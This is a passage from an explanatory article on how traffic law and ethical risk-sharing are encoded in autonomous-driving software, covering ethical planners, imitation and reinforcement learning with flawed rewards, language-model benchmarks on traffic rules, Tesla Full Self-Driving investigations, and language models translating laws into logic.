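Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. A "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one didn't consider risk at all. The ethical planner gave equal weight to each of its principles except responsibility, which the researchers left out because the other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

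Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The standard planner produced the highest risks for every group. The ethical planner put its own car at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but it put others at much lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary by IEAI, the Munich institute that funded the work, presents the result mainly as a warning about selfish software. Even under the ethical planner, vulnerable road users carried more risk than anyone else, because a collision hurts them more.

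The simulated crashes give weaker support. Total harm to people outside the car was about the same with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the risk model and partly to the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the clearest benefit is in the planner's own risk estimates, which it was designed to reduce.

The tests also used only one set of weights, which the researchers call an example. They leave the real weights and the ceiling to be decided by public agreement, and suggest that different countries or even individual users might choose differently. Letting users choose seems risky, because the passenger is the one person with a clear interest in a setting that favors the passenger.

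### Where the formula and the principle come apart

Ethical rules, like traffic laws, can lose their meaning when they are encoded, as the harm model shows. It treats an eighty-year-old and a twenty-year-old as equally likely to suffer serious injury in the same collision, because the researchers excluded age to avoid discrimination. But older people are more fragile, so the planner underestimates their risk and may give them less room than equal protection would require. The formula doesn't distinguish between ignoring age when deciding whose life matters and ignoring it when estimating who will get hurt.

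The probabilities account for uncertainty about where people will go, but like the safe-distance formula, they leave out anyone the sensors have missed. Hölzer notes that children are harder to detect because they are small, so software that doesn't take age into account can still treat them worse.

Taking an average has a less obvious effect. Suppose a manoeuvre gives the passenger a risk of 0.02 and the cyclist 0.06, and nobody else is around. The average is 0.04. If ten pedestrians are standing well back on the sidewalk at no risk, the average falls to less than 0.007, although the cyclist is in exactly as much danger. Risk now counts for less against progress, so the planner may accept a closer pass because there are bystanders. (The greatest-harm term doesn't shrink in this way, and the ceiling still applies.)

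Two errors in the 2022 version's printed formulas show how easily a principle can change when it is written as mathematics. In one formula, the final term repeats average risk where the text calls for responsibility, so coding it literally would cancel out average risk. Another formula divides the total risk by the number of people but does not do the same for the responsibility discounts. In the three-person case, a cyclist with a risk of 0.06 adds 0.02 to the average. If he is half responsible, the formula subtracts 0.03, so putting him in more danger would improve the plan's score. The text makes clear that the researchers did not intend this, and neither error affected the tests, which left responsibility out.

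The pedestrian in the three-person case sees the car drift towards her, and the cyclist sees it move away. Neither can tell whether it is making room, avoiding a pothole or about to turn. The car may also behave differently the next time. With a ceiling of 0.05 and weights that otherwise favour A, the car stays in its lane if the estimated risk to the cyclist is 0.049 and moves across if it is 0.051. Ordinary sensor noise could produce a difference that small.

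### Risk from the other person's side

A newer planner is designed to account for what other people can predict. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that the Munich planner calculates everyone's risk from the car's own information. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its data may show that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver has barely seen it coming and has much more reason to worry. They also report a dispute over the Munich planner's principles, which critics said were partly taken out of context and which can conflict in some scenarios.

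The new planner estimates how uncertain each road user is about what the car will do next. The more uncertain they are, the higher the risk from their perspective. The planner can then minimise the car's own risk (the "egoistic" setting), other people's risk ("altruistic") or both together ("collective"). Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 scenarios at T-junctions, merges and on a highway, repeating each one with low, moderate and high uncertainty where that affected the plan.

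Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic setting gave the worst overall result because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer.

Predictability also changed how the car drove. In one merge, when other drivers could predict fairly well what it would do, the car accelerated into a narrow gap between the first two vehicles. When they were less sure, it slowed down and joined behind the second vehicle, where there was more room. Consideration for others didn't slow the car much at the T-junctions, where it covered about 52 metres on average with the collective setting, nearly the same distance as with the egoistic one.

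This approach to surprise is promising but captures only part of the problem. The planner assumes that other people's best guess about the car's path is the path it has planned, and that they differ only in how confident they are. It can't represent a driver who is certain the car will go when it is about to stop, which is the kind of mistake behind many expectation mismatches. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of what other people expect from a car are still at an early stage. The simulated vehicles never reacted to the car.

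The collective setting also gives fairness less weight than its name suggests. It adds up everyone's risks, so it is a version of the least-total-risk principle with better information about who faces which risks. It has no ceiling on risk and no extra protection for the worst-off, and in the three-person case it would select A given the same estimates.

Other researchers have kept the Munich principles but built them into the car through training. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) trains a system to keep penalties low, with the penalties based on average risk, equality and greatest harm. It compares this with a selfish mode that counts only the risk to the car. Developers still have to choose the weights before training, and changing them later means retraining the system. An engineer then has to test the system's driving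 to find out how much room it gives a cyclist.

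## Learning the rules from human driving

Someone has to choose the weights for planners that distribute risk, the thresholds for rulebooks, and the definition of "dense traffic" for formal rules. Advocates of learned driving think much of this work is misguided. They argue that good driving depends on custom and judgment, which people can't write down because they mostly don't know how they do it. A large collection of recorded drives contains the customs even if no one can state them.

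Merging is probably the best example of driving behavior that no traffic code spells out. A driver on a busy entry ramp watches whether the car alongside is leaving a gap or closing it, edges over, and then merges or gives up depending on how the other driver reacts. Some habits are local. In Pittsburgh, drivers often let the first car turning left go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green, although the law gives the oncoming traffic priority. A car programmed only with the law would misjudge what the drivers facing it were about to do, but a model trained on recordings of Pittsburgh driving could learn the habit.

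Learning also avoids some awkward guesses. When Esterle and colleagues needed a number for overtaking at a "substantially higher" speed, they took one from a court ruling about trucks. Recordings show the speeds at which thousands of people actually overtook, in different weather and on roads of different widths, but they also show thousands of people speeding.

### Copying what drivers did

In imitation learning, engineers start with recordings that pair what a car's sensors picked up with the path the human driver then took. The model, a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, proposes a path from the same sensor data. Training changes the numbers to reduce an error such as

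error = average of (proposed position − recorded position)²

This formula contains no traffic rules, so the model learns to stop at stop signs only to the extent that stopping brings its path closer to the recorded ones.

A model that learns from human driving also learns common violations. Most vehicles in the German motorway recordings broke at least one formal rule, and a model that copied those drivers perfectly would follow too closely and speed about as often as they did.

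A model trained to imitate human drivers can even learn a violation that isn't in its data. Suppose 60 of 100 recorded drivers stop fully at a sign and 40 roll over the line at 2 metres per second. If nothing in the sensor data distinguishes the two groups, the speed with the smallest average squared error is 0.8 metres per second, so a model trained to minimise that error learns to creep across the line. Developers can avoid this averaging by having the model produce several candidate paths with a probability for each, but where most drivers roll through, the most likely path is still a violation.

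To remove unlawful drives before training, developers would need a test of lawfulness, which is the formal rule they hoped to avoid writing. Based on the motorway figures, they would also lose most of their data.

A subtler failure occurs when the model relies on something that accompanies the right action but isn't the reason for it. If other cars are already waiting at the line in nearly every recording of a red light, the model can achieve a low error on those recordings by stopping behind stationary cars and ignoring the light. It would then run a red light when no other cars are waiting. A model can also rely on the car's own speed, because a car that is stationary at one moment in a recording is usually still stationary the next. It may then stop at a light and fail to set off again.

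Comparing the model with more recordings may not reveal such errors, because those recordings contain the misleading cue too. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a study of how researchers test driving models, distinguishes open-loop tests, which measure how closely the model matches recorded drives, from closed-loop tests, in which the model drives in a simulator. Only in closed-loop tests does the model have to deal with the results of its own mistakes. If the car drifts half a metre out of its lane, for example, it is in a position that rarely appears in recordings of careful drivers, so the model may have learned little about how to get back.

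### Inferring what drivers wanted

Another approach is to infer the goals behind the driving. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the recorded drives would have been good choices. A planner can then use that function in situations that nobody recorded. In a related method, people compare pairs of trajectories, and the software fits a reward function to their preferences.

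Suppose the limit on a main road is 50 kilometres per hour and most drivers do 55, which saves them ten seconds. Software that learns a reward from their driving will give more weight to saving ten seconds than to avoiding 5 kilometres per hour of speeding. Unless the reward also depends on location, the car will make the same trade-off outside a school.

The recordings are also consistent with more than one set of goals. A driver may slow down on a narrow street beside a school because children might be nearby or because she has little room to pass. If the developers gave the software data on road width but not on schools, it will attribute her caution to the width, and the car won't slow down beside a school on a wide road.

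Knox, Allievi and colleagues note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) that methods for inferring a reward function from human driving have traditionally learned only the weights on attributes that people chose. A neural network can find its own attributes, but what it learns is hard to interpret. The researchers add that there is no apparent way to check an inferred reward without already knowing the correct one, so trusting it blindly is unacceptable in a car.

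### Setting the reward by hand

Reinforcement learning can work without examples from human drivers. The software tries actions, usually in a simulator, gets a score from the reward function after each step, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the expected total score. As Knox and colleagues point out, a planner's cost function is a reward with the sign reversed, so hand-written planners can suffer from the same mistakes as reward functions.

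A reward function might give +1 for each metre driven and −1,000 for each crash. A parked car would score zero. A car that crashed nine times on a 10-kilometre commute would gain 10,000 points and lose 9,000, so it would score higher than the parked car. So would any car that averaged less than one crash per kilometre.

The designer probably thought a penalty of 1,000 was severe, but the penalty would have to be 500 million to keep the car parked unless it could average 500,000 kilometres between crashes (an illustrative figure).

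This reward also has no term for traffic law. If each training session lasts a fixed time, a car that normally travels at 10 metres per second loses 400 points by waiting 40 seconds at a red light. If the designer adds a penalty of 100 points for running the light, the car still gains 300 points by running it. Running the light therefore increases the expected reward whenever the crash risk is below 30%, ignoring the metres the car would lose after a crash.

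Rewarding distance also causes problems. A car can keep earning reward by circling the block. A taxi that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues, who discuss a similar measure of progress, say that for their own commutes they would prefer the service that cancels.

They also describe how hard it is to reward a car for "obeying the law". One could use the legal penalties, but fines, time lost in court and perhaps jail have no common unit. Penalties also leave out the harm a violation does to other people. Converting everything to money would at least make the trade-offs visible, and the US Department of Transportation already values a prevented death at $11.6 million (the 2020 figure). But someone would still have to put a price on running a red light when nobody is hurt.

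### What the audit found

Knox and colleagues looked for mistakes of this kind in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from more specialised ones. They arbitrarily chose ten to study closely. Only one of the ten described its training problem completely, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

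Their simplest test compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten papers included enough information to calculate both scores, and seven of those nine rewards gave the crash a higher score. The +1 and −1,000 reward fails in the same way on a 3-kilometre trip, where the crashing car gains 1,500 points before it loses 1,000.

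A stricter test is to calculate how likely a safe arrival must be for setting out to score as well as staying parked. On a 1-kilometre trip with the same reward, arriving safely earns 1,000 points and crashing halfway loses 500, so setting out matches staying parked when one trip in three succeeds. Over three such trips, the car drives 2 kilometres and crashes twice, which averages one crash per kilometre, the same limit as before.

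Knox and colleagues converted each reward's balance point into kilometres per crash and compared it with estimates for American drivers. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would still accept a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, and the researchers say it shouldn't be held to real-world standards.)

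At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, rather than the results people want. Examples include staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, and steering straight at all times. These rewards can speed up learning but backfire when they conflict with safety. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

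All eight research teams that explained how they arrived at their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car's behaviour looked right. This catches blatant loopholes, which may be why the audit found none in the published papers. But it tests the reward only in the situations the researchers tried, with the learning method they were using.

One reasonable argument for low crash penalties is that a beginner crashes constantly, so under a realistic penalty it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a low penalty and raise it to the true value as the car gets better. That seems a sufficient answer if someone has worked out the true value.

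The audit shows that capable researchers published rewards whose implications they would almost certainly have rejected if someone had pointed them out. But it covers research projects from several years ago, and companies rarely publish their rewards, so it doesn't show what the cars now on the road were trained to maximise.

### Giving learned planners explicit rules

Few developers now rely on recordings alone to teach a car to follow traffic rules. Some add penalties for breaking rules in a later round of training, as in the work with the UK Highway Code described earlier. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that further training in an interactive simulation reduced collisions and kept the car within the permitted driving area more reliably, with little effect on its progress. These are the company's own results from 1,000 test scenes, and staying in the permitted area is only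 a small part of obeying traffic law.

Developers can also put a filter of hand-written rules around the model. Smirnova and colleagues did this with eight planners, leaving the planners unchanged but overriding their actions wherever a traffic sign applied, for example by braking hard before a stop line. All eight filtered planners then drove the same training scenes, the researchers kept up to two of the best successful drives from each, and a learned planner called PlanT-2 trained on the resulting 36,828 drives. PlanT-2 still learned by imitation, but it copied rule-abiding software instead of people.

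The extra training raised PlanT-2's success rate from 5.9% to 72.3%. The researchers counted a test drive as successful only if the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination, and some scenes included a forbidden shortcut. Planners without explicit rules succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of cases.

The low starting figures probably exaggerate how little the original planners had learned. The researchers' improvements to PlanT-2 included a new way to represent traffic signs and keep track of which one was in force. A planner that gets no information about a sign can obey it only by luck. The simulator also gives planners the location of everything, so the test doesn't measure whether they can detect signs. The improved model still failed in more than a quarter of the drives, which used new maps but the same kinds of sign it had trained on.

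A newer approach uses vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. A driving version can describe the scene, write a few sentences of reasoning and then choose an action. It may have learned some traffic law from the large amounts of text it was trained on. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Karim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system can also look up the relevant regulation and add it to the model's input. In principle, a developer could then update a rule by changing the text, without retraining the model.

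The written reasoning helps people spot mistakes, but the car won't necessarily act on it. In one test of *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for driving, another language model extracts the key objects and the decision from the reasoning. *Vision and Language* (2026) observes that benchmarks for such models usually check the description or the reasoning without establishing whether either makes the car better at braking or yielding.

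### Knowing the rules and obeying them

For *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (2025), Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar built a theory exam from the official driver's handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, D.C. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given handbook extracts and instructions to reason step by step, answered 92% of the text questions correctly, but only 77% of those on speed and distance limits. It recognised about 94% of traffic signs in simulated images. When it had to work out from an image who had the right of way at an intersection, it scored between 51% and 60%. Guessing would score 25% on those questions.

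GPT-4o is now an old model. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including some of the strongest from 2025, on questions about traffic rules in five countries. The easiest questions involve a single rule. In the hardest, one rule requires an action that another forbids, and the model has to decide which takes priority. OpenAI's GPT-5 pro scored highest on these conflicts.

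| What the question involves | GPT-5 pro with images | GPT-5 pro with a text description |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Several rules about fixed things, such as signs | 83.7% | 87.0% |
| Several rules about other road users | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| Rules of both kinds | 69.8% | 75.8% |
| Rules that conflict | 44.2% | 47.4% |

Replacing the images with text raised the score on rule conflicts by only three percentage points, so poor vision can't be the main problem. Thirty human drivers who answered a sample of the questions got more than 98% right. Extra training on the researchers' own questions helped smaller models considerably, but the best of these still reached only 60% on conflicts. Deciding which of two conflicting rules to follow is a central part of the custom and judgment that learned systems are supposed to pick up.

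Ma and colleagues also found that training one model on their questions brought its planned paths 17% closer to those of human drivers. This suggests the knowledge carried over to driving in some form, though a path can be closer to a human driver's without being more lawful.

Today's best models may do much better on these questions. In *DrivingBench* (2026), Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler had four recent general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of cones in a parking lot. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. But the course tested control of the car and had no traffic rules to obey.

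A driving model's high benchmark score can be misleading. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, LEAD and SimLingo, on 100 new scenarios: 75 with roadworks, 10 with pedestrians in the car's path, and 15 with people hidden from view. The models had scored about 95 and 85 out of 100 on a widely used simulator benchmark, but their scores fell to about 40 and 41 on the new scenarios.

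In clear daylight, LEAD ran red lights on 3 of 34 routes and SimLingo on 4 of 34. At foggy dusk, neither ran any on 33 routes. Since the violations happened when visibility was good, the researchers suspect that the models are weak at deciding what a visible signal requires. That is plausible, but the numbers are very small, and a model that relied on the wrong cue could produce the same pattern.

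In one stormy night scene, a child ran across the road. SimLingo hit the child at 36 kilometres per hour, 0.65 seconds after the child came into view. A human driver would hardly have had time to react either, so SimLingo's worst mistake was driving too fast before the child appeared. LEAD had 1.2 seconds to react, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 21 kilometres per hour.

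### Tesla's traffic violations

The largest public test of learned driving is Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system used on American roads. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that cameras and neural networks are the only way to a general solution. Despite the system's name, the cars NHTSA is investigating are not autonomous, because the software needs a driver who watches the road and can take over at any moment.

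In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars after reports that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software broke traffic laws. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six cases, a car entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. Other reports described cars changing into oncoming lanes. Some owners complained that the software misread traffic lights or didn't stop fully for them, and that Tesla had neither fixed nor acknowledged the problem.

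By December the count had risen to 62, Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers they must be ready to intervene. Regulators say many drivers in accidents reported that the car gave no warning before behaving erratically. NHTSA gave Tesla until February 23, 2026, to answer its questions. The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, in which the agency looks for a possible defect. It appears to be still open, with no published finding.

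A separate NHTSA investigation into how the software performs in glare, fog and dust has advanced to an engineering analysis. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, this step means the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant safety problem. It doesn't mean the agency has reached the same view about red lights.

Crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems have continued. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a New Jersey crash in which an 82-year-old died. Tesla's own data showed that its driver assistance was on. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) covers three more crashes for which federal filings listed one of these systems as engaged.

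These cases can't show how often the software breaks the law. There were only 62 reports from 2.9 million cars, but nobody files a report each time a car rolls past a stop sign, and an alert driver often brakes before a violation happens. The reports also can't show whether the cars do worse than people, because that would require comparable counts of violations for both.

Outsiders can't see what caused a violation. A car that runs a red light may have failed to detect the light, mistaken it for another lane's signal, or learned a bad habit from its training data. The supervising driver may also have pressed the accelerator. If the car uses a learned model, there may be no line of code that explains the violation. Tesla's rolling stops, by contrast, came from a feature that the company programmed deliberately and recalled in 2022.

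Public records contain little useful information. In the visibility investigation, Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Jalopnik also quotes the agency's finding that limits in Tesla's own data and labelling prevented "uniform identification and analysis of crash events", so some crashes may have gone unreported.

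Tesla now also runs robotaxis, where it is much harder to argue that a driver should have intervened. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition that accuses these cars of speeding in active school zones. The petition is based on three videos and covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. It involves no reported crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant it. A speed limit is about the easiest traffic rule to write as a formula, but a school-zone limit often applies only at certain hours or when lights are flashing. If the allegation is true, the cars may have missed the sign, misjudged whether the limit was in force, or copied the many human drivers who ignore it.

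## Whether a rule keeps its meaning in translation

An engineer who encodes a school-zone speed limit has to decide whether it applies when the lights are flashing but the school is closed. Most traffic laws raise questions like this. When a law is ambiguous, careful readers can disagree about what the formula should be, and somebody with authority has to choose a meaning because more checking cannot settle the question. Ambiguity is different from a transcription error, such as writing "and" where the law has "or", which anyone can find by carefully comparing the formula with the law.

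Measuring how often either happens is hard because almost no traffic law has an official formal version to compare a translation with. A partial substitute is to give the same law to two teams and see whether they produce the same rule.

### Two companies translate the same laws

Motional and Kontrol reported an experiment of this kind in 2022. Motional had developed the rulebook approach and was running autonomous vehicles in Nevada. Kontrol makes software that checks whether a vehicle complies with traffic law. They picked two Nevada laws. The yielding law, which depends on judgment, requires a driver approaching an intersection to give way to a vehicle that has already entered it from a different highway. The turn-signal law, which seemed to be mostly numbers, requires a driver to signal continuously for at least the last 100 feet before changing course in a business or residential district,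 and at least the last 300 feet anywhere else.

Both teams filled in the same template, which had fields for the rule's intent, its legal source, its scope (the conditions under which it applies) and its formulation (a logical statement that is true or false of a given stretch of driving). For a speed limit, the scope is every road with a speed limit, and the formulation is that the car never exceeds that limit. The teams could also add a violation metric.

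The two teams used much the same mathematics for distances and times but differed on what they were supposed to translate. Motional's team looked for the core intention of each law and wrote rules that satisfied both the intention and the wording, which made the rules broader and stricter than a literal reading. Kontrol's team kept as close to the text as possible and assumed that other parts of the traffic code covered anything the two sections left out, so its rules were narrow. Kontrol's software also has to check driving as it happens, and the team took into account computing time and the information available on the road.

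Fuller emphasized a rule's purpose, so he would probably have preferred Motional's method. But a team that writes a stricter rule than the legislature passed is partly making its own law. Kontrol's narrow rules avoid this, but they are safe only if somebody also translates the rest of the traffic code correctly.

Even these two laws left so much room for interpretation that the companies listed the points on which translators could differ instead of comparing their formulas in detail. They warned that a larger study might find a much wider range of readings. The experiment shows that competent teams can disagree about a short law, but two teams and two laws are too few to show how often this happens.

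### Where a car has to yield

To apply the yielding law, software first has to work out which vehicle must yield. This is easy if one car is already in the intersection, but harder if two cars arrive together or approach from different roads at very different speeds.

The translator also has to define the conflict area, the space that both vehicles' paths cover. A strict definition includes the whole intersection, so the yielding car may not enter until the other has left. A lenient definition includes only the patch where the paths overlap.

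Suppose a 5-metre car with priority drives through a 20-metre-wide intersection at 10 metres per second. Its rear leaves the intersection 2.5 seconds after its front enters. The other car's path crosses a 3-metre stretch that begins 5 metres into the intersection, and the car with priority clears that stretch after 1.3 seconds. If the other car enters the intersection at 1.5 seconds, it has failed to yield on the strict reading, which requires the whole intersection to be clear, but has yielded on the lenient reading, which requires only the shared stretch to be clear. The Munich group's intersection rules are closer to the lenient reading.

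A monitor also needs predictions during the drive, but there is no standard way to make them, and many companies have developed their own methods. Two monitors could therefore apply the same formula to the same car and get different results.

Some traffic laws also refer to safety without defining it. In Nevada, a driver entering a highway must yield "until the driver may proceed with reasonable safety". Whether it is reasonably safe to proceed depends partly on the vehicle's reaction time and brakes, yet most people would expect the same rule to apply to every vehicle.

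### A 300-foot signal in a 200-foot lane

Even the turn-signal law, which looked easy to translate, leaves a lot out. It applies when a driver turns "from a direct course", which, read literally, could include following a bend in the road. Nothing in it requires the left signal for a left turn, so the translator has to add that.

It also sets no maximum signalling distance. Kontrol left the maximum out, assuming another law would cover it. Motional worked one out from other sources and included it in its rule. A car that drives for a mile with its left indicator on and then turns left satisfies the literal rule but presumably breaks Motional's. Most drivers would side with Motional, since an indicator that has been on for a mile doesn't help them predict when the car will turn.

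A car that turns onto an 80-foot block and turns again at the end can't signal for the 100 feet the law requires. A human driver signals right away and makes the second turn, but a planner that treats the law as a hard limit would have to rule that turn out.

The companies also found a possible clash with another Nevada law, which limits a vehicle to 200 feet of travel in a centre turn lane (a lane in the middle of the road for left turns) before it turns left off the highway. Outside business and residential districts, the minimum signalling distance is 300 feet.

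Suppose a car switches on its left indicator 300 feet before entering the centre lane, drives 200 feet in that lane with the indicator still on, and then turns left. Whether the monitor classes this as legal depends on how it counts the signalling distance.

| Reading of the law | Signal counted for the left turn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the lane and turning left are separate changes of course, each with its own signal | 200 feet, all in the lane | 100 feet too short |
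| Any left signal during the last 300 feet counts | 200 feet in the lane and 100 feet before it | long enough |

The two laws conflict only if each change of course needs its own signal. In that case, no car can use the centre lane and obey both, because entering the lane later leaves even less room to signal. The car drives the same way under either reading, and nobody watching it would notice anything odd. Rules can be ambiguous even without vague words like "reasonable". Both laws give exact distances, but it is still hard to decide when one change of course ends and the next begins.

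Even with the right formula, a monitor has to determine whether the car is in a business or residential district, so someone has to mark the district on the map or the software has to recognise it. The monitor also needs a record of when the signal came on, but many real-time systems keep only a short piece of the trajectory. If the car changes its plan partway through a manoeuvre, a violation may become apparent only afterwards.

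### Asking a language model to translate

Translating laws by hand is slow, and somebody has to repeat the work when the law changes. A language model can do it in seconds and may also supply the background knowledge that human readers bring to a law. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested this on twenty rules about one road marking, the solid white line.

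The rules come from German court decisions on what the line means. Some are simple, such as a ban on using the oncoming lane to overtake. Others cover cases that people drafting a traffic code would be unlikely to think of. For example, a driver may not cross the line to identify someone whose offence had no harmful consequences. The researchers had translated the rules from German into English before the test began, so their meaning could already have shifted.

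The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translate each rule into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. They gave it a list of 60 predefined terms and tried three methods. In the four-stage method, the model first identified who must do what and under which conditions. It then described the road scene in plain words, including unstated facts the rule depends on, such as that the line separates opposing traffic. Next it wrote the logic, and finally it put the result in a standard format.

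| Method | What the model received | Correct rules |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages | The rule and detailed instructions, with no worked examples | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Direct translation | The rule and 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Simplified English | The rule rewritten in a more regular form of English, and 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Experts, whom the paper doesn't name, judged the results by hand. They counted a translation as correct if the program ran and was faithful to the original rule.

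The advantage of the four-stage method is less certain than the percentages suggest. It got four rules right that direct translation got wrong, but got one wrong that direct translation got right. The test covered only twenty rules, all about one kind of line, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

Some of the failures were transcription errors. For example, direct translation turned "or" into "and" in a rule about a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. All three methods failed on the same three rules. The first forbids a driver to start overtaking where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. Under the second, crossing the line does not in itself violate the separate ban on overtaking. The third allows a pedestrian crossing the road to trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane. The second and third don't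 tell a driver to do anything, which may be part of the difficulty. An engineer who encodes only drivers' duties could easily leave out the pedestrian rule, because it is about what people may expect of traffic.

Even in correct translations, the model often replaced a vague phrase with a term such as "safe_distance" without defining how far that was. This keeps the meaning of the original, but a car can't act on it. The model also often turned rules like "stop until the light turns green" into permanent prohibitions, because standard Prolog has no operators for time.

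Today's best models are well ahead of GPT-4.1 and would probably make fewer transcription errors, but they wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of vague terms. Even if a model's output gave 30 metres as a safe distance, with sensible reasons, the law would still not contain that number. Zin and colleagues accept that such thresholds have to come from outside the model.

### Finding the provisions that apply

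Before a car can obey a provision, its software has to recognise that the provision applies. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, studied this step using four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard, which they divided into 310 provisions. They defined 227 tags for features of a traffic scene, such as "T-intersection", and labelled each provision with the tags describing where it applies. They then tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small language model, could assign the same tags.

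Recall is the share of the correct tags that the model found. Precision is the share of the model's tags that were correct.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Model unaided | 95.6% | 19.3% |
| Model unaided, reasoning before it answers | 93.9% | 23.0% |
| Model that looks up official scenario definitions | 92.5% | 39.7% |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled provisions | 39.0% | 87.3% |
| Model with a trained "anchor" for each tag | 95.3% | 76.3% |

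For a provision with ten correct tags, the unaided model would typically list about fifty tags, including nine or ten of the correct ones. Jian and colleagues think it relied on what usually occurs together on real roads instead of on the conditions in the text. Traffic lights are often found at intersections and crosswalks, so the model tended to add tags for both to provisions that mentioned only traffic lights. Its recall was high because it assigned so many tags that it rarely missed a correct one. A driving model makes a similar mistake when it learns to stop behind stationary cars instead of stopping for the red light.

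Extra or missing tags can change what the law covers, because the researchers' system applies a provision only when the scene has all of that provision's tags. If the model wrongly adds "crosswalk" to a provision about traffic lights, the car will ignore that provision at any light without a crosswalk. If the model leaves out a tag, the provision applies too widely. The fine-tuned model missed most of the correct tags, so it would produce many errors of this second kind.

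The anchors are short strings of numbers, one for each tag, that the researchers trained on labelled provisions and added to the model's input. They left the model unchanged and had it answer a yes-or-no question about each pair of provision and tag. This greatly improved precision with almost no loss of recall, though about a quarter of the assigned tags were still wrong.

The researchers used their method to work out what a car must and must not do in 5,897 recorded Chinese traffic scenarios. Many of these were legally alike, so the more meaningful sample size is the 896 different combinations of tags among them. The researchers wrote the reference answers themselves and scored the model mainly on how many words its answers shared with theirs. On a scale from 0 to 1, their method scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions. The model without the method scored 0.23 and 0.15, although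 it did well on textbook-style questions from the driving-licence test.

Shared words are a weak measure of legal accuracy. "Keep at least 50 metres" and "keep at least 100 metres" share four of their five words, but a car that obeys the first could break the second. The scores also measure agreement with one team's interpretation. If the team chose one of two reasonable readings, a model that chose the other would lose points.

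A field test gives more practical support for the method. The researchers ran it as a compliance monitor at a national competition for 20 autonomous driving systems, with simulated traffic added to real roads. The monitor detected illegal manoeuvres across lane markings by 85% of the systems, and experts confirmed its results. But crossing a double solid line is among the easier violations to agree on, so the test doesn't show how the monitor handles ambiguous laws.

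### A second model as judge

Having another model check the work can reduce translation mistakes. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding model to translate a rule into a logic program, a judging model to assess whether the program matches the rule, and a compiler to check that the program is well formed. If either the judging model or the compiler rejects the program, the coding model receives the criticism and generates a new version.

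The test covered five models and seven rules. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced acceptable programs for all seven on the first attempt. Qwen3 27B produced two at first and six after revisions, but its judgments matched human reviewers' only about half the time. With Gemma 4 31B, the loop accepted all seven programs, although only six were correct.

The strong models' results are encouraging for transcription, but the researchers had already removed most of the ambiguity from the rules. Their rule for cyclists limits them to 25 kilometres per hour and requires them to use a bike lane if one is within 5 metres, except at intersections. Another rule limits motorcyclists to 50 kilometres per hour, with no exception for faster roads. A judge that compares the program with the motorcyclist rule can confirm that the number is 50, but this comparison doesn't test whether the rule states the law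 fairly.

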